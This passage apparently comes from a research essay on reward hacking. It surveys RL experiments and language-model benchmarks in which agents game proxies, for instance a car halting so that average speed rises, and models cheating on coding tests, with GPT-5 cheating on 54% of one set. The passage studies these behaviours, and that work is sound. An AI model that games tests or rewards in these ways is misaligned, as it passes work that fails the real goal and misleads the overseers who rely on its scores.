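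In one environment, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The true reward penalizes long commutes, while the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slightly slowed the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it could join. The many cars already on the highway then kept their speed, so the proxy rose, but the stopped car never reached its destination and the average commute became much longer.

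| What the researchers increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Change to the option class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Merging traffic | Rose | Fell suddenly past a certain size | Larger |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell | Larger |
| Training steps | Riverraid, an Atari game | Rose | Rose, then fell | None |
| Virus testing, which improved the agent's information | Pandemic policy | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly | Same rules, better information |

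The Riverraid result shows why this definition of optimization power is too broad, since longer training leaves the option class unchanged.

The effect of network size also depended on the proxy. As networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly for four of them. It didn't fall for the other four proxies, one of which rewarded a plane in Riverraid for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards improved. Even where true reward fell, it was usually still positively correlated with the proxy across simulated runs, so checking the correlation beforehand would have given little warning.

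Later tests on language models have had mixed results. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks that they can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer in that comparison, cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. But newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than an older one.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, because nearly all the models did well on the visible tests but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden ones. A likely reason the two benchmarks' results differ is that *SpecBench* tasks have honest solutions, which stronger models are better able to find, while on an impossible task extra capability can raise the score only through cheating.

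*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this explanation. It put the same two kinds of exploit into three puzzle games and varied the difficulty. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. In Wordle, where players guess a hidden word, the harder versions allowed fewer guesses. Models had fewer options in these versions, but the rate of cheating generally rose because honest play was less likely to succeed.

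In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models played simple grid games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the visible reward, but it didn't improve the hidden measure and sometimes lowered it. Reward design also matters. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a reward based only on outcomes made results worse on average even at 32 billion parameters, while one that took the answer into account improved them on average at every model size. As with learned reward models, policy size alone didn't predict the gap.

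### Does a larger option space have more flaws to find?

Someone who favours capacity could reply that the size of an option space predicts exposure to flaws, even if it doesn't predict the exact gap. Suppose each option independently has one chance in a thousand of exploiting a flaw in the proxy. The chance that a class contains an exploit is then about 5% with 50 options and 99% with 5,000. An owner who knew nothing else about two classes of cleaning plans would be right to worry more about the larger one.

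This argument is reasonable for short lists. For policy classes, the chance of containing an exploit is so close to 100% that size no longer distinguishes one class from another. In a class of 10⁷⁷ policies, even a flaw that affects one policy in 10⁷⁰ will almost certainly occur. The theorem for open sets supports the same conclusion, since it implies that nearly every proxy is hackable on the policy classes that engineers use. Systems then differ in how bad the exploits are and whether the search finds them.

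Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a version of the defence that avoids this problem by counting what evaluators fail to measure. An agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, and evaluators measure only some of them. Each of the agent's tools adds an aspect, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so the number of aspects grows with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact and evaluators can run three checks per tool, they cover about 92% of the aspects with 10 tools, 12% with 100 and 0.1% with 10,000.

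The fall in coverage follows from the assumptions, but Wang and Huang also conclude that the harm keeps growing as coverage falls. Their proof relies on an earlier result that shows only that some harm exists, and in their own model the harm can also shrink as coverage falls. Suppose that all aspects matter equally, that evaluators weight the measured ones correctly, that quality rises with the square root of effort, and that the evaluation accounts for 90% of the agent's motivation. Total quality is then 3% below the best possible with 10 tools and 42% below with 100, but only 4% below with 10,000. When evaluators measure almost nothing, the evaluation diverts little effort, and this agent has the right priorities for everything else. A real agent might not, but that is a further assumption about its goals.

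Evidence from agents that use tools gives the defence some support. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found more exploits in longer chains of tasks, where an agent has more possible courses of action, although longer chains are also harder. It also found much higher exploit rates among models trained with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a larger network. Simple changes to the environment that closed off exploits cut the rate by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without reducing task success.
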